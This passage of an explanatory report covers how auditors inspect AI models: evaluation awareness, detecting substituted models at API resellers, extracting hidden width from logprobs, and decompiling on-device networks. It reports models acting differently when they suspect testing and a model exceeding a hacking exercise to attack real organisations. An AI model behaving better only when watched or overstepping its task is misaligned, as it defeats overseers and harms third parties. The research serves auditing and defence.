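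The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details aren't, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. They took a description of the model planning a rhyme on "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, and turned the difference between the two versions back into a change in activations. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

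Enthusiasm for the older methods has declined. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey for general readers, concludes that maps of features generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. More encouragingly, thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that the company Goodfire estimated in preliminary work that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. He considers this important but oversold. Even if the estimate is right, an auditor who knows what each part responds to still has to work out what the parts do together.

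Anthropic has full access to its own models, so its use of white-box tools is a good sign of what they can do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

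There is a hurry because the main alternative, reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, is getting worse. Developers now catch a lot of bad behaviour this way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) see the same trend in AISI's tests of unreleased models, and report that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

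### Models that recognise a test

A query test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. AISI gave a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. The effect of this suspicion is hard to measure because only about 40 of every 1,000 test cases would show what the model does without it, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways.

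A model can consider the possibility without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, which is 43% of transcripts from automated audits. That figure counts only cases in which evidence from the model's internals connects the suspicion to a concrete choice. The two numbers don't conflict, because they come from different tests and measure different things. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it is.

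The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it less common. This fits the worry that models behave well when they think someone is watching, but OpenAI has since found the reverse.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison of six models' behaviour in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real sessions. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

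This probably happened because the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly thought it tested whether they respected warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it tested whether they resisted malicious instructions, in which case ignoring the text would be right. OpenAI had only six models and could only roughly match test cases to real ones. Still, an auditor can't assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests and lower the score to compensate. Test results may still be useful for ranking models, since in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* those that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

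Auditors who can only query a model may not notice that it suspects it is being tested, because it doesn't always write that suspicion down. Anthropic used its activation descriptions to look for unspoken suspicion and found it on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. No one can check these figures against what the model "believed", but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting a test to be more realistic lowered the measured suspicion, as it should.

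This is a stronger argument for internal access than anything in the three auditing studies. It requires only that the rate be higher in tests than in ordinary use, not that every description be right. Records of real use also help, and OpenAI needed them for its comparison, but an outside auditor who can only query the model has neither these records nor internal access.

The suspicion also matters outside the test, as a security incident in July 2026 shows. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation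 for AISI and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Anthropic investigated separately, with help from its interpretability team. Both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because their training improved or because they realised they were being tested. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic hasn't settled that question. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model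 reasons as though it is in a simulation.

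## What queries reveal about commercial AI services

The auditors in those experiments knew they were querying the same model each day, but customers of a commercial service have to trust the provider on this. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that no cryptographic proof backs the model name on a hosted service. A provider can cut costs by quantizing the weights (storing each in fewer bits) or by quietly using a cheaper model. Outsiders have become good at noticing such differences, and in 2024 researchers even recovered one layer of some OpenAI models. However, outsiders are much worse at finding out why a service changed.

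### Comparing two sets of answers

Because language models choose words at random, one model can answer the same question in two ways, and a single mismatch proves nothing. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied one to open models, whose weights anyone can download and run as a reference. It works like this:

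1. Send the same prompts to the reference and the service, several times each.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same character.
3. Compute D = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets). If both run the same model, D should be close to zero.
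4. Pool the answers, deal them at random into two groups and recompute D, many times over. If few random deals give a D as large as the real one, the two models probably differ.

(For the last step, Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh samples from the reference instead, with similar results.)

Suppose the only prompt asks for a colour in one word. The reference answers "red" five times and "blue" five times, while the service answers "red" nine times and "blue" once. If a matching pair scores 1 and any other pair 0, the averages are 0.444 within the reference, 0.8 within the service and 0.5 between them, so D = 0.444 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.244. Dealing the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten gives a D at least this large 14% of the time, so ten answers to one prompt aren't enough to show that the service differs from the reference.

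Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts with about ten answers each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

They then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model at one provider, from nine companies. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

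An auditor who can run the genuine model can also use its internal probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the test ranks that answer by probability against typically 100 answers from the local copy. If the models match, the ranks spread out evenly. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, which matters because a dishonest provider could recognise a test and send it to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this tactic among the ways to hide a substitution, along with randomly mixing in answers from the genuine model.

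### Resellers of closed models

Nobody outside the company can run a reference copy of a closed model, so an auditor has to compare a reseller with the official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They audited eight models at each of three resellers using LLMmap, a program that guesses a model's identity from its answers to set questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

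The weight of these 11 failures depends on how often LLMmap wrongly flags an honest service. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% on three endpoints they had set up to serve the models they named, which would mean about one false alarm in 24. But *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, and at that rate 7 or 8 of the 24 could be false alarms. However, *KBF* was promoting a rival method, and the lower rate fits better with the fact that all eight official services passed Zhang's test, which would happen only about 5% of the time at the higher rate.

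A service can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, but the three resellers' versions averaged about 37%, even though LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their rates of agreement with the official answers were almost identical, which suggests a common cause, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't find it.

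In their own method, Fang and colleagues ask about obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows. The genuine model tends to repeat the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its recorded ones on 1.3% of 224 questions. Because that figure could be low by chance, the researchers allow for a true rate as high as about 4.4%. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed on 13.4% and failed the test. Another's differed on 5.4% and passed, because a genuine model could easily differ that much by chance.

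The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. With only 16 endpoints, a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still produce no alarms 5% of the time, but a later test on 28 endpoints also raised none. The method still worked when honest services used different instructions and sampling settings. The test from Gao and colleagues raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 such trials because it detects any difference in the answers, even a harmless one. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

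Of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, seven failed the test, and six of those seven were sold as Claude. One or two failures would be expected by chance. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the cheaper version failed on five of them while the more expensive one failed on one. Outside tests can therefore reveal that a seller treats groups of customers differently. They can also detect partial substitution. In simulations, two rounds of questions had a 95% chance of catching a reseller who sent between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the models involved.

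### Watching for silent changes

An auditor can use the same reasoning to check whether a service has changed over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes sending the letter "x" every hour and recording the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the provider's computers process each request together with other people's. The method therefore compares the average of 24 readings with the average of the previous 24. In laboratory tests, it could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

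Over more than four months, these checks found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace returned log-probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, they looked for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. They set the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax, as low as the service allowed. At that setting, the service returns each tied token about half the time. If an update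 raises one token's score by 0.001, then at a temperature of 0.0001 the odds in its favor become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to 1, and the service returns that token almost every time.

An unchanged service would still give the same token three times in a row on a quarter of such prompts, but the chance of this happening on all of five prompts is about 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, at a cost equivalent to $0.52 per endpoint for a year of hourly checks. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

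### How output scores reveal a hidden width

Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. A language model's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, and a final table of weights turns that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The list's length, called the model's hidden width, is at most a few thousand, while vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the scores can't all vary independently.

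A model with a hidden width of 2 and four tokens could turn the hidden values a and b into the four scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden values | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that row C equals row A plus twice row B. Every further prompt will give some combination of A and B. Each row has four scores, but the rows span only two independent directions, so the hidden width is 2.

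Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used queries to recover token scores from commercial services. OpenAI's service returned only the top five log-probabilities, but it let users add a bonus of up to 100 to any token's score. The researchers gave the bonus to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was normally most likely. They then subtracted the bonus to get the four scores relative to that token's, and repeated this for other tokens and prompts.

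| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final weight table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers didn't extract the GPT-3.5 models' weight tables.

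The final table alone is far from an exportable model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues also tested the attack, the table has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the network. An exporter could write the table as a single MatMul node, but nothing in the file would compute that node's input. The attacker also recovers the table only up to an unknown mixing of its columns, because different weights can give the same scores, as with the rescaled copies of g. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the next layer, and the methods that can in theory recover whole networks work on much smaller and simpler ones.

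OpenAI and Google both changed their services afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest stopping customers from using bonuses and log-probabilities in the same request. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still raise a token's bonus until the model picks that token, then infer the token's score from the size of the bonus. A provider can also fake the model's width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. Removing log-probabilities altogether would protect the weights better but would also end the 14-cent monitoring.

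### Routing, filters and hidden instructions

All these tests measure whatever system answers the request, and that may not be one fixed model. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on the company's own service in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor testing through Google would almost certainly have missed the fault.

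The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to return to it. This undermines the statistics above, which treat each answer as an independent draw. If 16% of accounts were stuck on bad servers, 250 queries from one account would reveal little more than whether that account was among them. Sending one query from each of 20 accounts would give an auditor a 97% chance of reaching a bad server, though the auditor would still have to recognise the worse answer.

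When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That model was Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) gives Anthropic's early estimate that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. An identity test with everyday questions would therefore find Fable 5 almost every time, while a test of hacking skill might mostly measure Opus 4.8. Someone training a surrogate on Fable 5's answers could also end up imitating the weaker model.

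Three weeks later the filter changed while the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new classifier blocked a newly reported way around the safeguards, but also sent harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8 more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 solves 70% of a set of hacking problems and Opus 4.8 solves 20%. If the old filter diverts 80% of the problems to Opus 4.8, an auditor measures a score of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. If the new filter diverts 95%, the score drops to 22.5%, although neither model has changed.

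*Behold Mythos!* notes that users see a message when Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5, so a careful auditor can exclude those answers. The remaining answers still don't give a fair score for Fable 5, because they cover only the problems the filter didn't flag. The same underlying model also runs as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of approved organisations. Their results could differ widely from the public's even though the weights are the same.

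Hidden instructions can also change how a service behaves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok on X ran with altered instructions. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Causes, rare triggers and past versions

Querying a service is a good way to learn how it behaves on the inputs tested, whether that behavior has changed, and whether different customers get different results, but it rarely reveals the cause. Even with full access, Anthropic took weeks to trace the faults in its own service, partly because three overlapped and its usual tests had missed them. A provider's records can quickly answer questions that no number of queries could, as Together AI's changelog did.

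Queries still cannot find rare triggers, just as they cannot find g's spike. Monitoring may help if someone adds a backdoor to a running service by fine-tuning, because the extra training would probably shift the reply to "x" slightly. The auditor would then know roughly when the model changed, but not what the trigger was. If the backdoor was already there at the first reading, the auditor would see no such change.

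An auditor also can't use queries to bring back an earlier version of a model. After Together AI redirected its Mistral endpoint, anyone could still download the old model's weights and test them, though not necessarily with the provider's exact settings. But when the provider of a closed model replaces it, outsiders keep only the answers they saved. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified have shut down, so nobody can check which models produced the results that researchers obtained through them.

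## Recovering models from phone apps and compiled programs

A remote service keeps its model out of reach, but a phone or microcontroller that runs a model offline must store every weight and instruction needed to compute an answer. An investigator who has the device therefore has the whole model in some form, but may not be able to read it or compute gradients with it. The developer may have encrypted the file, stored it in a format that doesn't support gradients, or compiled the graph into machine code.

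### How many apps protect their models

Many developers leave the file unprotected. The largest of three surveys of Android apps, *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), covered about 210,000 apps collected from 2020 to 2023 and found 16,500 model files.

| Survey | Apps examined | Models without protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 16,500 | At least 42% of 211 models |
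| 2021 | 46,753 | 34% to 76%, depending on the app store |
| 2024 | About 210,000 | 49% of 16,500 files, or 34% of 3,000 distinct files |

In the 2019 survey, developers had obfuscated (disguised the contents of) 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%. That leaves 41.6% with neither protection, or more if some models had both.

The two figures for 2024 differ because many apps ship the same file. Unprotected files averaged about eight copies each, and protected ones about four. Part of this gap may arise because one model encrypted with two different keys counts as two files. Nayan and colleagues also found that the unprotected share rose over the four years. The more recent count from Apple's operating systems, described in the first section, isn't comparable because it covers Apple's own software.

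Even when a model file is readable, someone who extracts it may have to study the app's code to learn what the input means. The file for g, for example, shows that the input is a single number, but not whether that number is a temperature or a price.

### Getting gradients from an app's file

A phone only has to run its model forwards, so the TensorFlow Lite format doesn't support gradients. An investigator with a TensorFlow Lite file can read the weights and query the model without limit, but can't directly run a gradient attack or Neural Cleanse's search for backdoor triggers.

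One solution is to convert the file to ONNX and then to PyTorch, but some operators still prevent a gradient search from working. Quantized models, for example, round their intermediate values, and rounding has a slope of 0 almost everywhere. If f rounded its output to a whole number, raising x from 50 to 50.001 would change nothing, so the search would have no direction to follow. The converter has to replace such steps with ordinary decimal arithmetic.

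*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced REOM, a tool that automates the conversion. It converted 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models. Attacks that used the converted models succeeded up to 89% of the time, compared with about 10% for attacks through surrogate models, and needed changes to the input only a hundredth as large.

A model without the rounding differs slightly from the one on the phone, so an investigator who finds a failure in the converted version should repeat the test on the original file.

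### From machine code back to a graph

On devices that hold only compiled code, a compiler such as TVM or Glow has turned each operator, or a few merged operators, into a machine-code function tailored to its exact dimensions. An ordinary decompiler translates this machine code into something like C, but the output is long loops of arithmetic with no labels such as "ReLU".

*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a decompiler that turns a compiled neural network back into an ONNX file. It works because an operator computes the same formula whichever compiler translated it.

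Suppose a compiler has turned g into two functions. The first computes

h[j] = max(0, x·w[j] + b[j]), for j = 0 and j = 1

and the second adds up h[j]·v[j]. The machine code has memory addresses in place of the names w, b and v. A real compiler might remove such short loops, but on a larger network DnD follows these steps:

1. **Find the operators.** DnD lists the functions that contain nested loops or call mathematical routines. The function that calls the most of them is probably the one that runs the network, and DnD discards any candidates it doesn't call.
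2. **Measure the loops.** For each loop, DnD works out the counter's starting value, its step and the number of repetitions. Here j takes two values, so the layer has two units.
3. **Extract the formula.** DnD uses symbolic execution, which follows the instructions with symbols such as j in place of numbers. Every pass through a loop does the same arithmetic on different data, so one pass is enough.
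4. **Name the operator.** DnD compares the formula with templates, which Wu and colleagues made by compiling known ONNX operators and analysing them in the same way. The formula for h matches a fully connected layer followed by ReLU.
5. **Connect the graph.** The second function reads from the addresses where the first one writes, so the second operator follows the first.
6. **Read the weights.** DnD looks up the addresses for w, b and v, finds 1, 1, 0, −99.9, 1 and 1000, and writes everything to an ONNX file.

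None of this requires an input above 99.9, so the second unit's weights are as easy to read as the first's.

Compilers make the third and fourth steps harder by merging operators and writing out loops as repeated instructions. DnD detects the repetition and restores the loop, and it separates any ReLU merged into the operator before it. A fully connected layer and a convolution (which slides a small table of weights across a picture) both multiply and add, so their formulas have the same structure. DnD distinguishes them by counting loops, since a fully connected layer needs two and a convolution needs at least four.

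Wu and colleagues tested DnD on 15 programs compiled from three image networks, using two compilers and three types of processor. The largest network had 3.4 million parameters. Every recovered graph matched the original, and the recovered and original networks gave the same label for all 10,000 test inputs. Matching labels is a weaker test than matching scores, because a small error in a weight may not change the winning label.

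They also copied a program from an NXP microcontroller through its debugging port and recovered the image classifier inside. The classifier normally labeled 88.4% of pictures correctly. A gradient attack prepared on the recovered network cut this to 11.4%, while a black-box attack with the same limit on changes to the pictures cut it only to 57.3%.

### Recovering dimensions by watching the program run

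*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents BTD ("Bin to DNN"), a decompiler for neural networks compiled to run on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers. BTD uses a small trained neural network to identify the operators in each function from its processor instructions. It then runs the program once and records the memory addresses each function uses for its inputs and outputs to work out how the operators connect.

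Any input in the right format works, even a meaningless picture, because these networks run every operator regardless of the input. For example, at x = 50, a program for g still loads the weight 1000, even though it multiplies that weight by 0.

To find an operator's dimensions, BTD records the instructions, keeps those that affect the output, and uses symbolic execution to turn them into a formula. Suppose the formula for one output of a convolution multiplies four input values by four weights, and the inputs lie 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the first one. Each number takes 4 bytes, so these are positions 0, 1, 3 and 4. The positions form two adjacent pairs, so the filter (the sliding table of weights) is 2 × 2. The second pair starts three positions after the first, so the picture is three pixels wide.

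BTD works out the number of filters from the size of the memory region that holds the weights. If the region contains 256 weights and each filter uses four, there are 64 filters. BTD then copies the weights and puts them back in standard order, since compilers often rearrange them for speed.

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 programs from eight versions of three compilers, TVM, Glow and NNFusion. The networks had up to 138 million parameters. To check the results, Liu and colleagues recompiled the recovered networks and compared their labels and scores with those of the original programs. BTD recovered 59 of the 65 correctly.

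All six failures involved ResNet18, an image network, compiled with TVM. BTD's built-in rules could detect and repair three of them. In the other three, BTD misread the order of about 73,000 of the network's 11.7 million weights and gave no warning. Liu and colleagues corrected the error using the original model, which an investigator usually wouldn't have. Without it, the investigator would have to notice that the recovered network and the device produce different outputs.

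### Language models as decompilers

BTD's first step, naming operators, may also be less reliable than its results suggest. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that about 58% of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data, as did 18% for Glow. When BTD was retrained without the overlap, its average accuracy at this step was between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler and version. The paper presents a rival tool, but the overlap is a serious flaw in the original test. The flaw doesn't affect the rest of BTD's method, which still recovered the networks perfectly once somebody corrected the operator names.

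NeuroDeX gives the output of an ordinary decompiler to a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, and asks it to name the operator. For programs from TVM, NeuroDeX first narrows the options using the dimensions of the inputs and outputs. It recovers other settings by experiment. For example, for an operator that takes the largest value in each patch of a picture, it records a real input and output, then computes the result with different patch sizes until one matches the recorded output.

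On 88 ordinary programs, NeuroDeX correctly named about 99% of TVM's operators and 98% of Glow's. The language model sometimes made odd mistakes. For example, one program multiplied by 0.00591716, or 1/169, which shows that it was averaging a 13 × 13 patch, but the model's output was 17. After such errors were fixed, some by hand, the recovered networks gave the same results as the programs, except that one network's scores differed.

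Quantized programs are harder to recover models from because the compiler mixes the scaling factors for the rounded weights with other multiplications, so NeuroDeX can't always read the factors from the code. It estimates the missing ones by training on the program's outputs for 5,000 images while keeping the recovered weights fixed. Across eight programs, the recovered model's top label matched the original's in 72% of tests on average, but in only 26.4% for one program.

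Even that was far better than training a surrogate. When the researchers kept the correct graph but trained all the weights from scratch on the same 5,000 pictures, agreement never exceeded 0.6%. The networks chose among 1,000 labels, and 5,000 answers were far too few to learn millions of weights.

### Identifying operators from their inputs and outputs

DnD and BTD need code that reflects the network's structure, but many devices use an interpreter, a general-purpose program that reads the network from a separate file and calls the same convolution code for every convolution. If the file is in a known format, a decompiler is unnecessary. However, some manufacturers use secret formats or run part of the network on a special chip that outsiders can't observe.

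*NeuroScope* (2025), from the group behind DnD, identifies operators from their input and output values. In g at x = 50, for example, the inputs 50 and −49.9 produce 50 and 0, so the operator is probably ReLU. At x = 100 the inputs are 100 and 0.1, and ReLU returns both unchanged, so that run is much less informative. The tool therefore records ten runs and takes a majority vote. The group trained its classifier on 1.2 million artificial examples of 12 operators.

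To observe operators that normally run on a special chip, the researchers make the chip unavailable, for example by removing the software library that controls it. Many systems then run those operators on the main processor instead, where a debugger can read the intermediate values.

They tested six combinations of device and network, repeating the recovery 100 times for each. The recovered graph was completely correct in 92% to 100% of the attempts, and every error confused the operator that averages a patch with the similar one that takes its maximum. They also analysed a manufacturer's classifier stored in a secret format. They recovered 58 operators in the same arrangement as MobileNet v2, a well-known public design, but had no original to check this against.

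NeuroScope writes its result as ONNX but doesn't recover the weights, so an investigator couldn't use it to tell g from the version of f with a spare path. It would also almost certainly identify a custom operator as ReLU if the operator behaved like ReLU except on one rare input, an error that reading the code avoids.

### What stops these methods

**Encryption and obfuscation.** The decompilers need readable machine code, so encryption stops them until somebody decrypts the program. Decryption adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. But an app that works offline needs access to the key, and earlier researchers found keys inside the app packages. Obfuscated code could also cause errors in BTD's classifier and NeuroDeX's language model, though it might slow the network down.

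DnD could handle 59 of the 70 operators in 37 widely used models, which was enough for 30 of the models. The other 11 include operators that sort or search, which DnD's formulas can't express. DnD skips unsupported operators and reports where their code is, so an investigator can examine it by hand. NeuroScope doesn't support the transformer blocks that language models use. Most tests of all four tools involved image networks.

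**New compilers and chips.** Tools that rely on how a compiler arranges weights or passes data between functions may fail when the compiler changes. Graphics chips are a bigger obstacle. Their makers keep many details of the instructions secret, so DnD and BTD don't support them. NeuroScope's method of hiding the chip also fails on systems that can't fall back on the main processor, such as Nvidia's TensorRT on its Jetson devices.

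**Protected hardware.** Some processors have a secure area whose memory other programs can't read. These areas are often small and slow, so developers may put only part of a network inside. One design, ShadowNet, runs most of the arithmetic outside the secure area but on transformed weights, so somebody who copied them wouldn't have the real ones. A manufacturer can also disable the debugging port, which would have blocked the recovery from the NXP microcontroller.

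Investigators who can't read the program may still learn about the model from physical side channels, such as the program's running time, power use, radio emissions or pattern of memory access. For example, a larger layer usually takes longer to run and reads more memory. These signals mostly reveal the types and sizes of layers, but some attacks also estimate weights. One attack recovered a whole model by recording the traffic between a computer's processor and its graphics chip.

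Side-channel methods often need special equipment or a program running on the same processor as the model. They can also be hard to use outside the laboratory. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of one such tool, DeepSniffer, but the tool failed on models from real apps.

### Tools that also serve thieves

The researchers who build these tools usually present them as attacks. Liu and colleagues report finding about 151 times as many adversarial examples in 20 minutes with access to a decompiled network as by querying the program. A competitor could use the same tools to copy a model that cost millions to train. Doing so may breach a licence or trade-secret law, and an investigator who recovers a model without permission could face the same problem.

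Investigators can't always get the model from its developer. The company may have closed, refuse to help, or be under suspicion itself. Even a helpful developer may supply a file that differs from the version on the device. Wu and colleagues list detecting backdoors and repairing models among the uses of decompilation. Liu and colleagues moved recovered networks to new hardware, which could help an owner who has lost the original.

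The risk of theft is a better reason to control who may use a recovered model than to deny these tools to investigators. The code for DnD, BTD and NeuroScope is already public, and roughly half of the model files in Android apps have no protection, so a thief can copy them without these tools. Stronger protection would stop more thieves, but also investigators with a lawful reason to examine the device. Both may still be able to get past ordinary file encryption, because the app has to decrypt the model in memory before running it.

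## Recovering a running model from computer memory

Even if the stored file is encrypted, a running network's graph, weights and code are normally readable somewhere in memory. Two tools from a Georgia Tech group, AiP and ZEN, can take a memory image, which is a copy of all of that memory at one moment, and rebuild a network that runs on another computer. AiP recovers the weights and structure, and ZEN also recovers the code. Both worked on every model in their tests, but the researchers controlled the computers whose memory they copied. In a real investigation, getting a complete memory image may be harder than rebuilding the model from it.

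### When the stored file isn't enough

Oygenblik and colleagues, who built AiP, give several reasons an investigator might be unable to use a stored copy of the model. The file may be encrypted, or the device may load its model from a server in a country where the investigator has no authority. If the model has kept learning since its release, as in Apple's Face ID, even the manufacturer's file is out of date.

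Attaching analysis tools to the running program might crash it and destroy the evidence. With a memory image, an investigator can work on a copy.

Rebuilding a model from memory is unnecessary if the model file is still on the disk, unchanged. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines the traces that chatbots leave on the computers of people who run them at home. With llama.cpp, a program for running such models, the computer's command history can contain the path to the model file.

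### How AiP rebuilds a network

In a computer with a graphics processor (GPU), the weights usually sit in the GPU's own memory as long runs of unlabelled numbers. Nothing there shows where one tensor ends and the next begins. That information is in the main memory, in the data structures of Python and of the framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. AiP therefore starts in main memory and works towards the GPU:

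1. **Find the program.** The operating system keeps a list of running programs, and AiP follows it to the Python program that runs the network.
2. **Find the model object.** Python's garbage collector keeps track of objects so that it can delete the ones no longer in use. AiP searches these objects for one that looks like a network, for example because its type is "ResNet", and checks that it contains layers.
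3. **List the tensors.** The model object gives the type of each layer and the names and shapes of its tensors, but often not the weights themselves.
4. **Match the tensors.** AiP searches the program's memory for tensors with those names and shapes. It discards any that contain invalid addresses or have a reference count of zero, which means that nothing in the program uses them anymore.
5. **Read the weights.** Each remaining tensor object leads to the address of its numbers. If that address is in GPU memory, AiP reads the numbers from the GPU image.
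6. **Rehost the network.** AiP creates an empty network with the same layers in a new program and fills in the weights.

Suppose a device shipped with f, in the version with a spare second path, and later training turned it into g by changing the last weight from 0 to 1000. Its memory might contain these tensor objects, with invented addresses:

| Name | Shape | Reference count | GPU address | Numbers at that address |
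| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W1 | 1 × 2 | 1 | 5000 | 1, 1 |
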